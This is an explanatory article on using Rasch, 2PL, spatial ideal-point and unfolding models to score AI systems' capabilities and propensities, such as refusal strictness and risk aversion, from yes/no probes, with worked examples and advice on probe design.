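# Item response and ideal-point models for measuring AI traits from yes/no probes

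## How yes/no answers become a score on a hidden trait

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use answers to individual questions to estimate where each respondent falls on a trait that can't be observed directly. Psychologists and testing organisations developed it for people. In a mathematics exam, for example, the answers are right or wrong and the trait is skill in mathematics. Political scientists use the closely related ideal-point model to place legislators on a line from left to right by their votes. Over the past decade, researchers have applied the same equations to AI systems. They first measured what the systems can do, and have lately begun to measure how they tend to behave, such as how readily they refuse requests or how much risk they accept.

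The respondent is an AI system in one fixed configuration, such as one version of a language model with one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and one set of sampling settings. Each question or task is a probe, which the testing literature calls an item. The researcher codes each answer as 1 or 0 and enters it in a response matrix, with one row per system and one column per probe.

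### What a percentage hides

In the invented matrix below, four systems face five requests, and a 1 means that the system refused.

| System | Malware to attack a hospital | Phishing email for staff training | How to pick a lock | Which cleaners never to mix | Murder scene for a novel | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
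| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

X and Y both score 60%, but X refused the three requests that these systems refuse most often, while Y explained how to pick a lock and refused to write the murder scene, which even W wrote. Every system refused the hospital request, so it adds 20 points to every score and doesn't help distinguish the systems. If the researcher replaced it with a request that every system fulfils, W would drop from 80% to 60% without any change in W. The percentage depends on both the system and the list of requests, and we can't separate their effects from the percentage alone.

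In their textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) describe this as the gap between scoring and measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is also only a score, but people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they know how mercury expands with heat. A share of correct answers comes with no similar explanation of what produced it. The matrices used in practice are far larger than the one above. One that Truong and Koyejo analyse, from a public leaderboard, covers 4,416 language models and 21,176 questions.

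### One curve per probe

An item response model assigns one number to each system and one to each probe. The system's number is its latent trait, written θ (theta), which in the table would be its strictness in refusing. The probe's number is its location, written b, the trait level at which a system answers 1 half the time. Both numbers are on the same scale, so only strict systems refuse a request with a high b. People who design school tests call b "difficulty", but that word makes little sense for refusals.

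The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(1) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the system's location θ and the probe's location b. The odds of a 1 (the chance of a 1 divided by the chance of a 0) equal e^(θ − b), so if one system is one unit above another, its odds are e (about 2.7) times as high on every probe. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Truong and Koyejo regard it as his real contribution, since others had already written down the formula.

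Probes also differ in how sharply they separate systems. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination a, a positive number that sets the steepness of the curve:

P(1) = σ(a(θ − b))

For a probe with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a system at θ = 0 answers 1 with probability σ(1.5 × (0 − 0.5)) = σ(−0.75) = 0.32, and a system at θ = 1 does so with probability σ(0.75) = 0.68. With a = 0.5, these probabilities would be 0.44 and 0.56, so the answer would provide very little information about θ. The Rasch model is the special case in which every probe has a = 1.

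The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts usually put the zero at the average of the panel, the set of systems whose answers they use to estimate the probes' parameters, so a θ of 0 means only "average for this panel". Some papers also multiply a by 1.702, an old convention that makes the logistic curve nearly coincide with the cumulative normal curve. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) does this, so a discrimination of 1 in its notation is 1.702 in the notation used here.

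### Same total, different positions

Suppose that the probes' a and b are known and a system has answered. For any candidate θ the model gives the probability of the whole row of answers: multiply P(1) for every 1 and 1 − P(1) for every 0. The maximum-likelihood position is the θ that makes this product largest. Taking the logarithm, differentiating with respect to θ and setting the result to zero leaves one equation, in which y is the coded answer and j runs over the probes:

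Σ aⱼyⱼ = Σ aⱼσ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

On the left stands the sum of the discriminations of the probes that the system answered with 1. On the right stands the value that this sum would take on average for a system at θ. The right side climbs steadily as θ rises, so at most one θ balances the two. (A system that answers 1 to everything has no finite solution, because the right side never quite reaches the full sum.)

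Suppose four probes all have b = 0, but two are sharp (a = 2) and two are weak (a = 0.5). System A says yes only to the sharp pair and system B only to the weak pair, so each gives two yes answers out of four. For these probes, the right side of the equation is 4σ(2θ) + σ(0.5θ). System A's left side is 2 + 2 = 4, which gives θ ≈ 0.86, since 4 × 0.848 + 0.606 is 4.00 after rounding. System B's left side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives θ ≈ −0.86.

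The reason is that a system with a high θ is less likely to say no to a sharp probe than to a weak one. At θ = 0.86, a system says no to a weak probe about 39% of the time, so A's two no answers to weak probes are unsurprising. It says no to a sharp probe only 15% of the time, and B did that twice. A's answers are about 13 times as probable at +0.86 as at −0.86. But four answers are not much evidence, and the standard error of each position is about 0.93.

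*Microstate Response Model* (2026) puts the same result more simply. Under the 2PL, scoring amounts to a weighted count, with the discriminations as weights. A's weighted count, rescaled to run from 0 to 4, is 3.2, and B's is 0.8. Under the Rasch model, all the weights are equal, so the count is the plain total.

These weights don't depend on location. Once every system has answered the same probes, a yes to a hard probe counts for no more than a yes to an easy one with the same discrimination. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), which applies the 2PL to medical benchmarks, says that correct answers to hard, highly discriminating questions add more to the estimate than answers to easy ones, but in the 2PL only the discrimination has that effect. Location matters when systems answer different sets of probes, because it then changes the right side of the equation.

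Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues (2018), in *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order*, measured how much reordering this causes in practice, using the answers of 63,498 students to one 75-question form of Chile's 2016 university admission test in mathematics. They looked for pairs in which one student correctly answered at least as many questions as another, and harder ones when the two lists were lined up from hardest to easiest, yet received the lower 2PL position. About 98% of the students were ranked above at least one student who had done better than them in this sense, and one student was ranked above 21,054 such students. Some students with 20 correct answers were ranked above a student with 30.

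Lacourly and colleagues regard this as a threat to fairness, and for an exam it is hard to disagree, because a candidate cannot know which questions carry the most weight. But if the 2PL holds and the discriminations are right, the ranking makes the best use of the answers, and the plain total discards information. The dispute depends on whether the discriminations are right. In the example with four probes, A's whole lead over B comes from them. If all four are set to the same value, both systems score 0, and if the sharp and weak labels are swapped, B leads by the same 1.72 units.

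The researcher estimates these values from the panel's answers. A probe gets a high discrimination when the systems that answer 1 to it also tend to answer 1 to the others. A panel of people can run to tens of thousands, as in Chile. Takayama and Shimizu point out that evaluations of language models often have only tens or hundreds of distinct respondents, and that asking the same system again may reduce noise without adding a respondent. With so few respondents, a couple of unusual systems can inflate the estimated discrimination of a mediocre probe, which then gets too much weight in every score.

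Under the Rasch model, the plain total contains all the information that the answers hold about θ. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) describes a neglected 1988 proof that respondents with a higher total have a higher θ on average, which holds under the 2PL as well. The total can still put individual pairs in the wrong order, and it gives A and B the same score although the 2PL separates them. But it needs no estimated weights, so errors in those weights cannot affect it. With a small panel, it is useful to compute both the total and the 2PL score and, where they disagree, to look at which probes cause the disagreement.

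Researchers have long disagreed about what a measurement model is for. Followers of Rasch require all probes to have equal discrimination and discard those that don't, because unequal slopes make the response curves cross. For example, a system at θ = −1 says yes to a sharp probe at b = 0 with probability 0.12 and to a weak probe at the same location with probability 0.38. At θ = +1 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.62, so which probe is harder to say yes to depends on the system answering. Others reply that real probes differ in sharpness and that a model should describe the data. Truong and Koyejo take a middle course and use the simpler Rasch model where it fits adequately. With small panels of AI systems, another reason to start with the Rasch model is that it has half as many probe parameters to estimate.

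### What the equations take for granted

Both models assume a single trait, so every systematic difference between two systems' answers must come from the difference between their scores on that trait. System Y in the table may not fit this assumption. It explains lock-picking but refuses to write a murder scene, so it may be cautious about fiction and relaxed about tools. In that case, no single strictness score would describe it.

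They also assume that the curve has a known shape and always rises with θ. On a multiple-choice test, a system that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing, so the three-parameter model adds a floor to the curve, at about 0.25 when there are four options. For opinions, the curve may not always rise, because respondents at both extremes can reject a moderate statement. Unfolding models allow for this by using a curve with a peak.

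Local independence is the assumption that answers are unrelated once θ is known, which lets us multiply their probabilities in the likelihood. If the two sharp probes in the example were paraphrases of one question, System A's two yeses would count the same evidence twice. Removing the duplicate would lower System A's position from 0.86 to 0.47.

Finally, the position has to stay the same during the test. A person may tire or learn. An AI system can change because its provider updates it partway through, or because the researcher asks all the probes in one conversation, where earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. Running each probe in a separate session under fixed settings keeps earlier answers out of the input, but it also makes the probability harder to interpret. Truong and Koyejo note that a system with its sampling randomness turned off often gives the same answer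 every time, in which case its chance of a yes to a given probe is 0 or 1, not 0.68. A workable reading of 0.68 is that such a system would answer yes to about two thirds of a large set of probes with the same a and b.

The equation returns a θ for almost any row of answers, even answers to unrelated questions, so the score can be meaningless. Calling it a measurement assumes that one underlying property caused the answers. Truong and Koyejo also describe rival statistical models in which skills influence one another directly and have no common cause.

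### Capability and propensity

Answers to a mathematics problem are easy to code, with 1 meaning correct. The trait is then a capability, something a system can do, and more of it is never worse. Even here, the score measures something narrower than the word "ability" suggests. Takayama and Shimizu define ability as performance within a given benchmark and evaluation protocol, not as general intelligence or reasoning. When they combined records of one multiple-choice benchmark from two public leaderboards, they found that estimated ability shifted systematically between the two protocols.

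A propensity is something a system tends to do, such as refuse, flatter, gamble or lean left. The question "Should the state own the railways?" has no correct answer, so the researcher has to decide what a 1 stands for, and that decision determines what θ means. If 1 stands for yes, a high θ might equally reflect support for public ownership or a habit of saying yes.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, keep the idea of success but change the curve. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A system with too much risk aversion takes the $10 and one with too little chooses the chance of $500, and both fail. Success is therefore likely only within a band of risk aversion, which they place between −3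 and 1 on their scale. They build the curve by multiplying a rising logistic curve by a falling one. As the upper edge of the band goes to infinity, the model reduces to the ordinary 2PL.

Yet a rising curve would suit the same answers if the researcher coded 1 for "took the certain $10", because that choice becomes more likely as risk aversion grows. Whether a propensity needs a peaked curve therefore depends partly on whether a 1 records a good outcome or a direction of behaviour. Researchers can use Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' approach to judge whether a system's caution suits a task. Coding by direction is more natural if they only want to know how cautious the system is.

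Capability also affects answers to probes meant to measure propensities. A system that fails to see why a request is dangerous will comply, and its ignorance will look like leniency in the matrix. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions, about 250 for each propensity, so that a wrong choice would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill.

### From school tests to language models

In 1952 Frederic Lord, a statistician at the American testing organisation ETS, published a two-parameter model that used the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one. *Individual random effects model for differences in trait distribution among respondents* counts it as the first item response model. Rasch's book followed in 1960. Allan Birnbaum had meanwhile worked out the logistic version, and *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, traces the 2PL to his 1968 contribution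 to the textbook in which Lord and Melvin Novick set out the general framework. A lack of computing power delayed practical use of the models. Large testing programmes adopted them only from the 1980s, after Lord's 1980 book had explained them to practitioners.

Researchers first applied item response models to machine-learning systems in 2016. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who published a fuller account in 2019, treated classifiers as the test-takers and single data points as the items. John Lalor and colleagues had people label pairs of sentences for a language-understanding task, then used the resulting scale to evaluate software. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) replaced the people with 1,000 small neural networks. They varied the amount of training data and corrupted some of the labels so that the networks would range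 from weak to strong. They then fitted a Rasch model to the networks' answers and compared the item locations with those from human answers. The rank correlation was 0.41 for the sentence task and 0.33 for judging whether film reviews were positive, and a more complex network raised these figures to 0.50 and 0.39. By comparison, two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.99. Item difficulty for people was thus only loosely related to item difficulty for these networks, so a researcher who gives a human questionnaire to a model cannot assume that the human item locations still apply.

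By 2026, researchers were using the method widely to evaluate language models. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* applies it to medical benchmarks, and Takayama and Shimizu list work that uses it for adaptive testing, shorter benchmarks and joint scales for humans and AI.

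## Choosing between a rising and a peaked response curve

For exam questions, it is safe to assume that the curve always rises with the trait. For opinions and tendencies, the choice of curve depends on what a "no" means. A legislator who votes against a bill may want less than the bill offers, or may want more.

### Two outcomes give a rising curve

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced the ideal-point model in the 1980s for votes in the US Congress. The version closest to item response theory comes from Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*. Each legislator has an ideal point θ, the policy that he or she would like best. A vote offers two outcomes on the same scale: Y if the bill passes and N if it fails. The legislator dislikes each outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from θ, so the advantage of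 yes over no is

(θ − N)² − (θ − Y)² = 2(Y − N)(θ − (Y + N)/2)

The θ² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line in θ. Legislators also respond to things that the scale doesn't capture, so the model adds a random error to the value of each outcome. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the probability of a yes is

P(1) = σ(2(Y − N)(θ − (Y + N)/2))

This is the 2PL with a = 2(Y − N) and b = (Y + N)/2. The location b is the midpoint between the two outcomes, where a legislator is indifferent. If the yes outcome is to the left of the no outcome, a is negative and the curve falls. Clinton and Jackman (2009) call their version "quadratic-normal" because its errors are normally distributed, so the cumulative normal curve replaces σ. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, note that the choice between σ and the cumulative normal curve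 makes little practical difference for legislative votes.

For a bill with Y = 1 and N = 0, a = 2 and b = 0.5. A legislator at θ = 0.2 is nearer to the status quo and votes yes with probability σ(−0.6) = 0.35. A legislator at θ = 3 is far from both outcomes and dislikes both, but the bill gives the smaller loss (4 against 9), so the probability of a yes is 0.99. Under this model, the most extreme supporters are the most likely to vote yes.

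A low discrimination can mean that the two outcomes are close together or that the random errors are large, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. Notation also differs between papers. Gerrish and Blei write the curve as σ(aθ + b), so their b is an intercept, which they call the bill's popularity, and the point of indifference is −b/a.

The squared loss is an assumption, and other utility functions give other curves. Lewis and Poole point out that NOMINATE, Poole and Rosenthal's scaling method, uses a bell-shaped utility function. A legislator far from both outcomes then gets almost no utility from either, so the probability of a yes moves back towards one half. But it never drops below one half for legislators closer to the yes outcome, so even this curve cannot describe an extremist who firmly rejects a moderate bill.

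Political scientists and psychologists use the term "ideal point" for different things, so it's easy to choose the wrong software. In political science, the ideal point is the voter's favourite policy, and the response curve usually rises or falls steadily. In psychometrics, an "ideal-point model" is normally one in which agreement peaks near the statement's position and declines on both sides. It is less ambiguous to call the first a "spatial ideal-point model" and the second an "unfolding model". The models differ because a legislator chooses between two definite outcomes, while a survey respondent compares a statement with his or her own view, so a "no" can mean any view other than the one stated.

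### When both ends say no

Suppose we want to measure how strict AI systems are about refusing requests, and we ask them whether they agree with five statements. The first three say an assistant should refuse to write malware, phishing templates and murder scenes, respectively. The fourth says an assistant should explain lock-picking, but only with a legal warning. The fifth says it should discuss drug doses, but only in general terms. In this invented example, the systems run from the most lenient (J) to the strictest (M), and a 1 means yes.

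| System | Refuse malware | Refuse phishing templates | Refuse murder scenes | Lock-picking with a warning | Drug doses in general terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

J rejects the last two statements because it sees no need for a warning or for vagueness, while M rejects them because it would not answer at all. The Rasch model uses only the total score, so it places M level with K and below L, although M is the strictest of the four systems. Reversing the coding of the last two statements correctly raises M's score to 5 but also raises J's to 2, which puts the most lenient system above K and level with L. The same problem can arise with political questions, since a system far to the left and one far to the right may both reject a small rise in the minimum wage.

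The 2PL limits the harm from a moderate statement only when the panel is balanced. If the panel has about as many systems at one end as at the other, agreement with the statement is almost unrelated to the rest of the answers, so its estimated discrimination is near zero. The statement then does little harm but adds no useful information. If most of the panel lies between the lenient end and the middle, the statement looks like a good rising probe and gets a high discrimination. The few strict systems then get much lower trait estimates because they reject it.

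Something like this happened with votes in the US House of Representatives, in a pattern political scientists call "ends against the middle". Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, examined the 2019–2021 House, in which four left-wing Democrats known as the Squad often opposed their own leadership. A standard spatial model with steadily rising or falling curves ranked the four as centrists because they had voted with the Republicans on some bills. Such a model can only explain a mixed record by placing the legislator between the parties. Unfolding models ranked them among the most liberal Democrats, which fits the policies they campaigned for.

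On the first vote on the rules of the new House, most Democrats and three moderate Republicans voted yes. Most Republicans voted no, as did a few Democrats, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, who are among the most liberal members. Lei and Rodriguez estimated a peaked curve for this vote. In the procedural vote just before it, all 230 Democrats present voted yes and all 197 Republicans present voted no. For that vote, they estimated a curve that falls steadily from left to right.

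### Unfolding models

Lei and Rodriguez derive the peaked curve by adding a third outcome to the spatial model. The legislator can say yes to Y, or no because he or she prefers something lower (N₁) or something higher (N₂). Only the yes or no goes on record. A yes requires that Y beat both alternatives, and with a convenient choice of error distribution the probability is

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a₁(θ − d₁)) + e^(−a₂(θ − d₂)))

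Here a₁ = 2(Y − N₁) and d₁ = (Y + N₁)/2, as in the model with two outcomes, and a₂ and d₂ are the same expressions with N₂ in place of N₁. Since Y lies between N₁ and N₂, a₁ and a₂ have opposite signs. With Y = 0, N₁ = −2 and N₂ = 2, the probability of a yes is 0.96 at θ = 0, 0.50 at θ = 1 or −1, and 0.02 at θ = 2 or −2. As N₂ goes to infinity, the last term vanishes and the rising 2PL remains, so the same model can describe both kinds of probe. Lei and Rodriguez use normal errors in their data analysis, which gives the "probit unfolding model".

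The older and better-known unfolding model is the generalized graded unfolding model, or GGUM, which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin published in 2000 for attitude surveys. For yes/no answers its formula simplifies to

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(aτ)(e^(a(θ − b)) + e^(−a(θ − b)) − 1))

where b is the position of the peak and τ is a negative number that controls the width. With a = 1 and τ = −2, the probability is 0.88 at the peak, 0.53 two units away and 0.12 four units away. The two sides are always mirror images, a restriction that Lei and Rodriguez consider arbitrary and that their own model drops.

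Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) brought the GGUM to political science in *Ends Against the Middle*. They report that it gives almost the same positions as a standard item response model when the extremes do not vote together, which may be a reason to use an unfolding model every time. Evidence from Congress also supports this. Lei and Rodriguez compared models on 18 successive Houses, using a score that rewards good fit and penalises complexity, and the probit unfolding model beat the standard spatial model in all of them. The practical consequences varied a great deal, though, and in the House of 1993 to 1995 all the models ranked the members in nearly the same order.

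Choosing a curve requires more caution for AI systems, partly because there are fewer respondents from which to estimate each probe's parameters. A probe has one parameter in the Rasch model, two in the 2PL, three in the GGUM and four in the probit unfolding model. The House has more than 400 members whose votes can be used to estimate these parameters, while a panel of 30 AI systems provides only 30 yes/no answers per probe.

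The other reason is that a "no" to a peaked probe can come from either side of the peak. If all the probes peak near 0 and a system answers "no" to all of them, positions far to the left and far to the right fit its answers equally well. Shi, Rodriguez and Lei (2025) give a real example from the US Supreme Court in *pumBayes*, a software package for these models. Their estimate for Justice Hugo Black in 1967 has two separate peaks, and averaging them would give a position that the data do not favour. A questionnaire for AI systems therefore needs some probes with rising or falling curves, or with peaks spread widely along the scale, to determine which side a system is on.

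### A band of acceptable behaviour

The curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use has a peak for a different reason: a 1 records the best choice, which a system can miss through too much or too little of a propensity. Each probe has an ideal band from b_l to b_u. Their name for the model, 2x2PL, refers to its two logistic curves with two parameters each:

P(1) = A · σ(a_l(θ − b_l)) · σ(a_u(b_u − θ))

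With A = 1, this product gives too low a probability of success at the middle of the band. For the band from −3 to 1 in the paper's risk example, with both slopes set to 1, the probability at the midpoint, θ = −1, is only σ(2)² = 0.78. For a band from 0 to 1 it would be 0.39, so a system with exactly the right propensity would fail more often than not. A narrow band is meant to imply that few systems succeed, but the best-placed system should still do well.

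They correct this in two steps. Let r be half the width of the band, and give both sides the same slope a. They first make the slope steeper for narrow bands:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

They then choose A so that the curve reaches exactly 1 at the midpoint:

P(1) = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

For the band from −3 to 1, r is 2 and a′ is 1.65. The probability is now 1 at the midpoint, 0.54 at either edge and 0.04 at θ = 3. Each edge still means roughly what b means in the 2PL, the level at which the system succeeds half the time. The paper proves that with a = 1 the probability at the edge stays between 0.50 and 0.57 for every width.

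These corrections keep the 2PL as a limiting case. As b_u goes to infinity, so does r. Then e^(1/r) approaches 1, so a′ approaches a, and both σ(a′r) and the falling curve approach 1. This leaves the rising 2PL, σ(a(θ − b_l)). If b_l goes to minus infinity instead, the model reduces to a falling 2PL.

A probe needs two numbers because a single location can't distinguish a probe where the propensity is irrelevant from one that requires perfect neutrality. Both bands are centered at 0, but the first is infinitely wide and the second has zero width.

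If a curve reaches exactly 1, a single wrong answer rules out the midpoint of that probe's band as the system's position, no matter how many other answers support it. Real systems occasionally slip for reasons unrelated to the propensity, and the formula has no term for these slips. The unfolding models above avoid this problem because their curves stay below 1.

### Prompting systems along the scale

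Once the bands are known, only the system's θ is unknown, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimate it by maximum likelihood. To test whether the estimates respond to behaviour, they deliberately changed the behaviour of twelve language models on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion versus extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. The main text gives about 250 probes per propensity, but an appendix gives between 348 and 359. Every probe has three options, one for each direction of bias and a third that no strongly biased system should pick.

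Each system answered under seven system prompts, graded from −3 to +3, and once with no system prompt. For risk aversion, the system was told to prefer certainty absolutely at +3, to show no systematic preference at 0, and to seek the greatest possible upside at −3. The prompted level was correlated with the measured θ across the seven prompts.

The correlation between prompted and measured levels was 0.90 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of system and propensity. For red against blue, it was above 0.9 for every system. The measurement clearly registers large, deliberate changes in behaviour, but a correlation over seven points is a lenient test and doesn't show that the units match. One Ministral system had a correlation of 0.96 on the introversion scale, yet the prompt for −2 produced a measured level of −0.53 and the prompt for +2 produced 1.91. The prompts also describe much the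 same levels as the rubrics behind the bands, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an unprompted system's score is right.

Introversion had the weakest results, with only four of the twelve correlations at 0.9 or above. The correlation was 0.12 for Nemotron and 0.30 for the reasoning version of Qwen 3-4B. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that Nemotron resisted the prompts, but the scoring method may also explain the low correlations. A system that fails nearly every probe could be far out in either direction, and an estimate based only on success and failure can place it on the wrong side. Under the prompt for extreme introversion, the measured level was +2.74 for Nemotron and +3.16 for Qwen, close to the extraverted end. GPT-4o and Gemma 3, which had the next-lowest correlations, also scored on the extraverted side under this prompt, but their standard errors were too large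 for the sign to be meaningful.

This would be easy to check, because each probe has a separate option for each direction of bias. If Nemotron kept choosing the solitary option, the prompt worked and the estimate was wrong. Coding the same answers by direction, with 1 for the sociable option, would have preserved the direction of each choice.

For OpenAI's o1 under the lowest ultracrepidarianism prompt, the estimate of θ was −13.68 with a standard error of 393, so the answers put no useful limit on θ. Including this one value lowers the correlation from above 0.95 to 0.72.

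A small standard error can also mislead, because its calculation depends on the curve being right. With no system prompt, GPT-4o and o1 both had an estimated risk aversion of −1.34, with a standard error of 0.02. But their pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was −0.03. A value of 0 normally means that the curve fits no better than giving every probe the same chance of success, so here the curve explained nothing about which probes the systems got wrong.

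### Bands from a rubric instead of a panel

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to set the bands instead of estimating them from a panel's answers. GPT-4.1 read every probe alongside a written rubric describing each level from −3 to +3. Starting at 0 and working outwards, it judged whether an agent at the next level would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time. The last level with a yes in each direction became that edge of the band.

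Annotating probes against a rubric lets a researcher score a single system without testing any others, and the score doesn't change when someone adds a new system to the panel. A score of zero means "unbiased according to the rubric", which is more informative than "average for this panel". Researchers can also annotate new probes as they arrive, and this has been used to predict success on other benchmarks, with modest gains.

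The drawback is that errors in the bands distort the score but are not reflected in its standard error. Suppose the true band runs from −2 to 3 and the annotator puts the lower edge at −1. With a = 1, the predicted chance of success for a system at θ = −2 drops from 0.52 to 0.17. A panel's answers would show that such a probe is easier than its label suggests. With fixed bands, the unexpected successes shift the system's score instead.

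A larger collection of probes gives some idea of how common such errors are. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides rubrics and 8,376 probes for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, altruism and conformity. GPT-4o wrote each probe with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then annotated the probe's band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the probes, and both edges were within one level for 83.2%. Exact agreement depended heavily on the intended band, occurring for 59.7% of the probes intended to run from −2 to +3 but only 7.7% of those intended to run from 0 to +3.

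These figures measure how closely two AI systems agreed when working from the same rubrics. Romero and colleagues state that there is no ground truth for the right band, and they did not estimate any system's θ in this comparison. If both systems misread a rubric in the same way, agreement would be high and the scores would still be wrong. Answers from a panel partly address this problem, because a researcher can take systems whose position is well established from other probes and check whether their success falls to about one half at the annotated edge.

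It is also unclear how often the battery needs a peaked curve. Romero and colleagues built each probe to separate two neighbouring levels on one side of the scale, so every intended band reaches either −3 or +3. For a band from −2 to +3, the upper edge is just the end of the rubric, so a system with an even stronger positive bias should still choose the right option. But if the researcher enters 3 into the formula as a true upper edge, the model gives a system at θ = 3 only about a 50% chance of choosing that option. A rising 2PL suits such a probe better, and a falling one suits a band that starts at −3.

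### Which curve to use, and how to check it

The choice of curve should depend on what the answers record. If a system at the very top of the trait and one at the very bottom would give the same coded answer to a probe, the curve for that probe has a peak.

| What a 1 records | Example | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer to a test of capability | A mathematics problem | Rising (Rasch or 2PL) |
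| The choice of one direction over the other | $10 for certain instead of a 50% chance of $30 | Rising or falling (2PL) |
| Agreement with a moderate statement | Explain lock-picking, but only with a warning | Peaked (GGUM or probit unfolding) |
| Success where too much and too little both fail | The best of three gambles, with a tempting wrong option on each side | Peaked (2x2PL) |

With a panel of a few dozen systems, it's usually better to change the probe than to fit a more complicated curve. The lock-picking statement becomes a rising probe if the system has to choose between explaining with a warning and refusing. A second probe can have it choose between explaining with and without the warning. A peaked model is worth its extra parameters when the probes already exist and nobody can change them, or when success at the task is what matters.

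To check whether a probe has been given the wrong curve, an analyst can score every system on other probes that clearly point in one direction, divide the systems into low, middle and high groups by score, and compare how often each group says yes to the suspect probe. With ten systems in each group, two yes answers in the low group, eight in the middle and two in the high group would be strong evidence of a peak, because the middle group's rate differs from each of the others by 60 percentage points, more than three times the standard error of that difference. Thirty systems are too few to detect small peaks. The grouping scores need to exclude other moderate statements, because those could put the strictest systems in the wrong group.

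With enough data to fit both kinds of model, the researcher can also compare their fits and rankings. Shi and colleagues did this for the House of 2019 to 2021, using a score that balances fit against complexity, where lower is better. The unfolding model scored 79,352 and the standard spatial model scored 83,649. The rankings were more informative than these scores, because the four representatives whose ranks differed most between the models were the four members of the Squad. When a system is in the middle of one ranking and at the end of the other, the probes it answered differently from its neighbours are worth reading closely.

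A second trait could also explain such a system's answers. Gerrish and Blei fitted a standard spatial model to votes in the House from 2009 to 2010. It accounted for 98% of all votes but only 80% of those cast by Ron Paul, a Texas Republican. They attribute this to his views on particular subjects, above all his opposition to foreign military involvement. If a system's unexpected answers all concern one subject, the model probably needs a second trait, but if they occur on moderate statements about many subjects, a peaked curve is more likely.

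A more direct test for AI systems is to ask each one that rejects a statement whether the statement goes too far or not far enough. If systems at both ends of the trait scale reject it but give opposite answers to this follow-up, the probe has a peaked response curve. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery describe a similar pattern in judges who dissent from the same decision for opposite reasons, which the judges explain in their written opinions.

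Even a clean result holds only for the range that the panel covers. If every system in the panel is more lenient than the peak of the lock-picking statement, agreement will rise steadily with strictness, and a 2PL will fit well. A very strict system tested later will then get a score that is too low.

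## Writing the probes and coding the answers

A questionnaire starts with a written definition of the trait, because the definition determines which probes belong and what a 1 stands for. Refusal strictness, for example, might be defined as the tendency to decline requests that have an ordinary use but could also help someone do harm. This definition excludes requests for malware to attack a hospital, which have no ordinary use, and questions about whether an assistant *should* refuse something, which ask for an opinion. The format of the probes can also change the result a great deal. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, measured the same twelve tendencies with 240 statements that language models rated as descriptions of themselves and with 60 four-option scenarios. The two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated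 orders, with a mean correlation of −0.07.

Contreras's statements describe behaviour that an outsider could observe ("I tend to", not "I feel"), avoid absolutes and make no comparisons with other systems. Having other people read the drafts also helps. For *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) had eight experts and peers mark each draft statement about US politics as valid, to be rephrased or to be removed, and ended up with 105 statements.

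The probes' locations should cover the range where the systems are likely to fall. If 20 Rasch probes all have b = 0, the standard error is 0.45 for a system at θ = 0 but 1.05 for one at θ = 3, which answers almost every probe with 1. If the same number of probes are spread evenly from −3 to 3, the standard errors are 0.59 at θ = 0 and 0.77 at θ = 3. Writers can only guess the locations in advance, for example by drafting milder and more dangerous versions of a request. They can later check their guesses against the panel's answers.

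### Forward and reverse keying

"Should an assistant refuse to explain how to pick a lock?" is a forward-keyed probe, because a yes indicates strictness. "Should an assistant give drug doses to anyone who asks?" is reverse-keyed, so the researcher codes "no" as 1. Below, four invented systems answer 20 probes, first with ten of each kind and then with all 20 forward-keyed.

| System | Yes to 10 forward | Yes to 10 reverse | Score, balanced | Score, all forward |
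|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Always yes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

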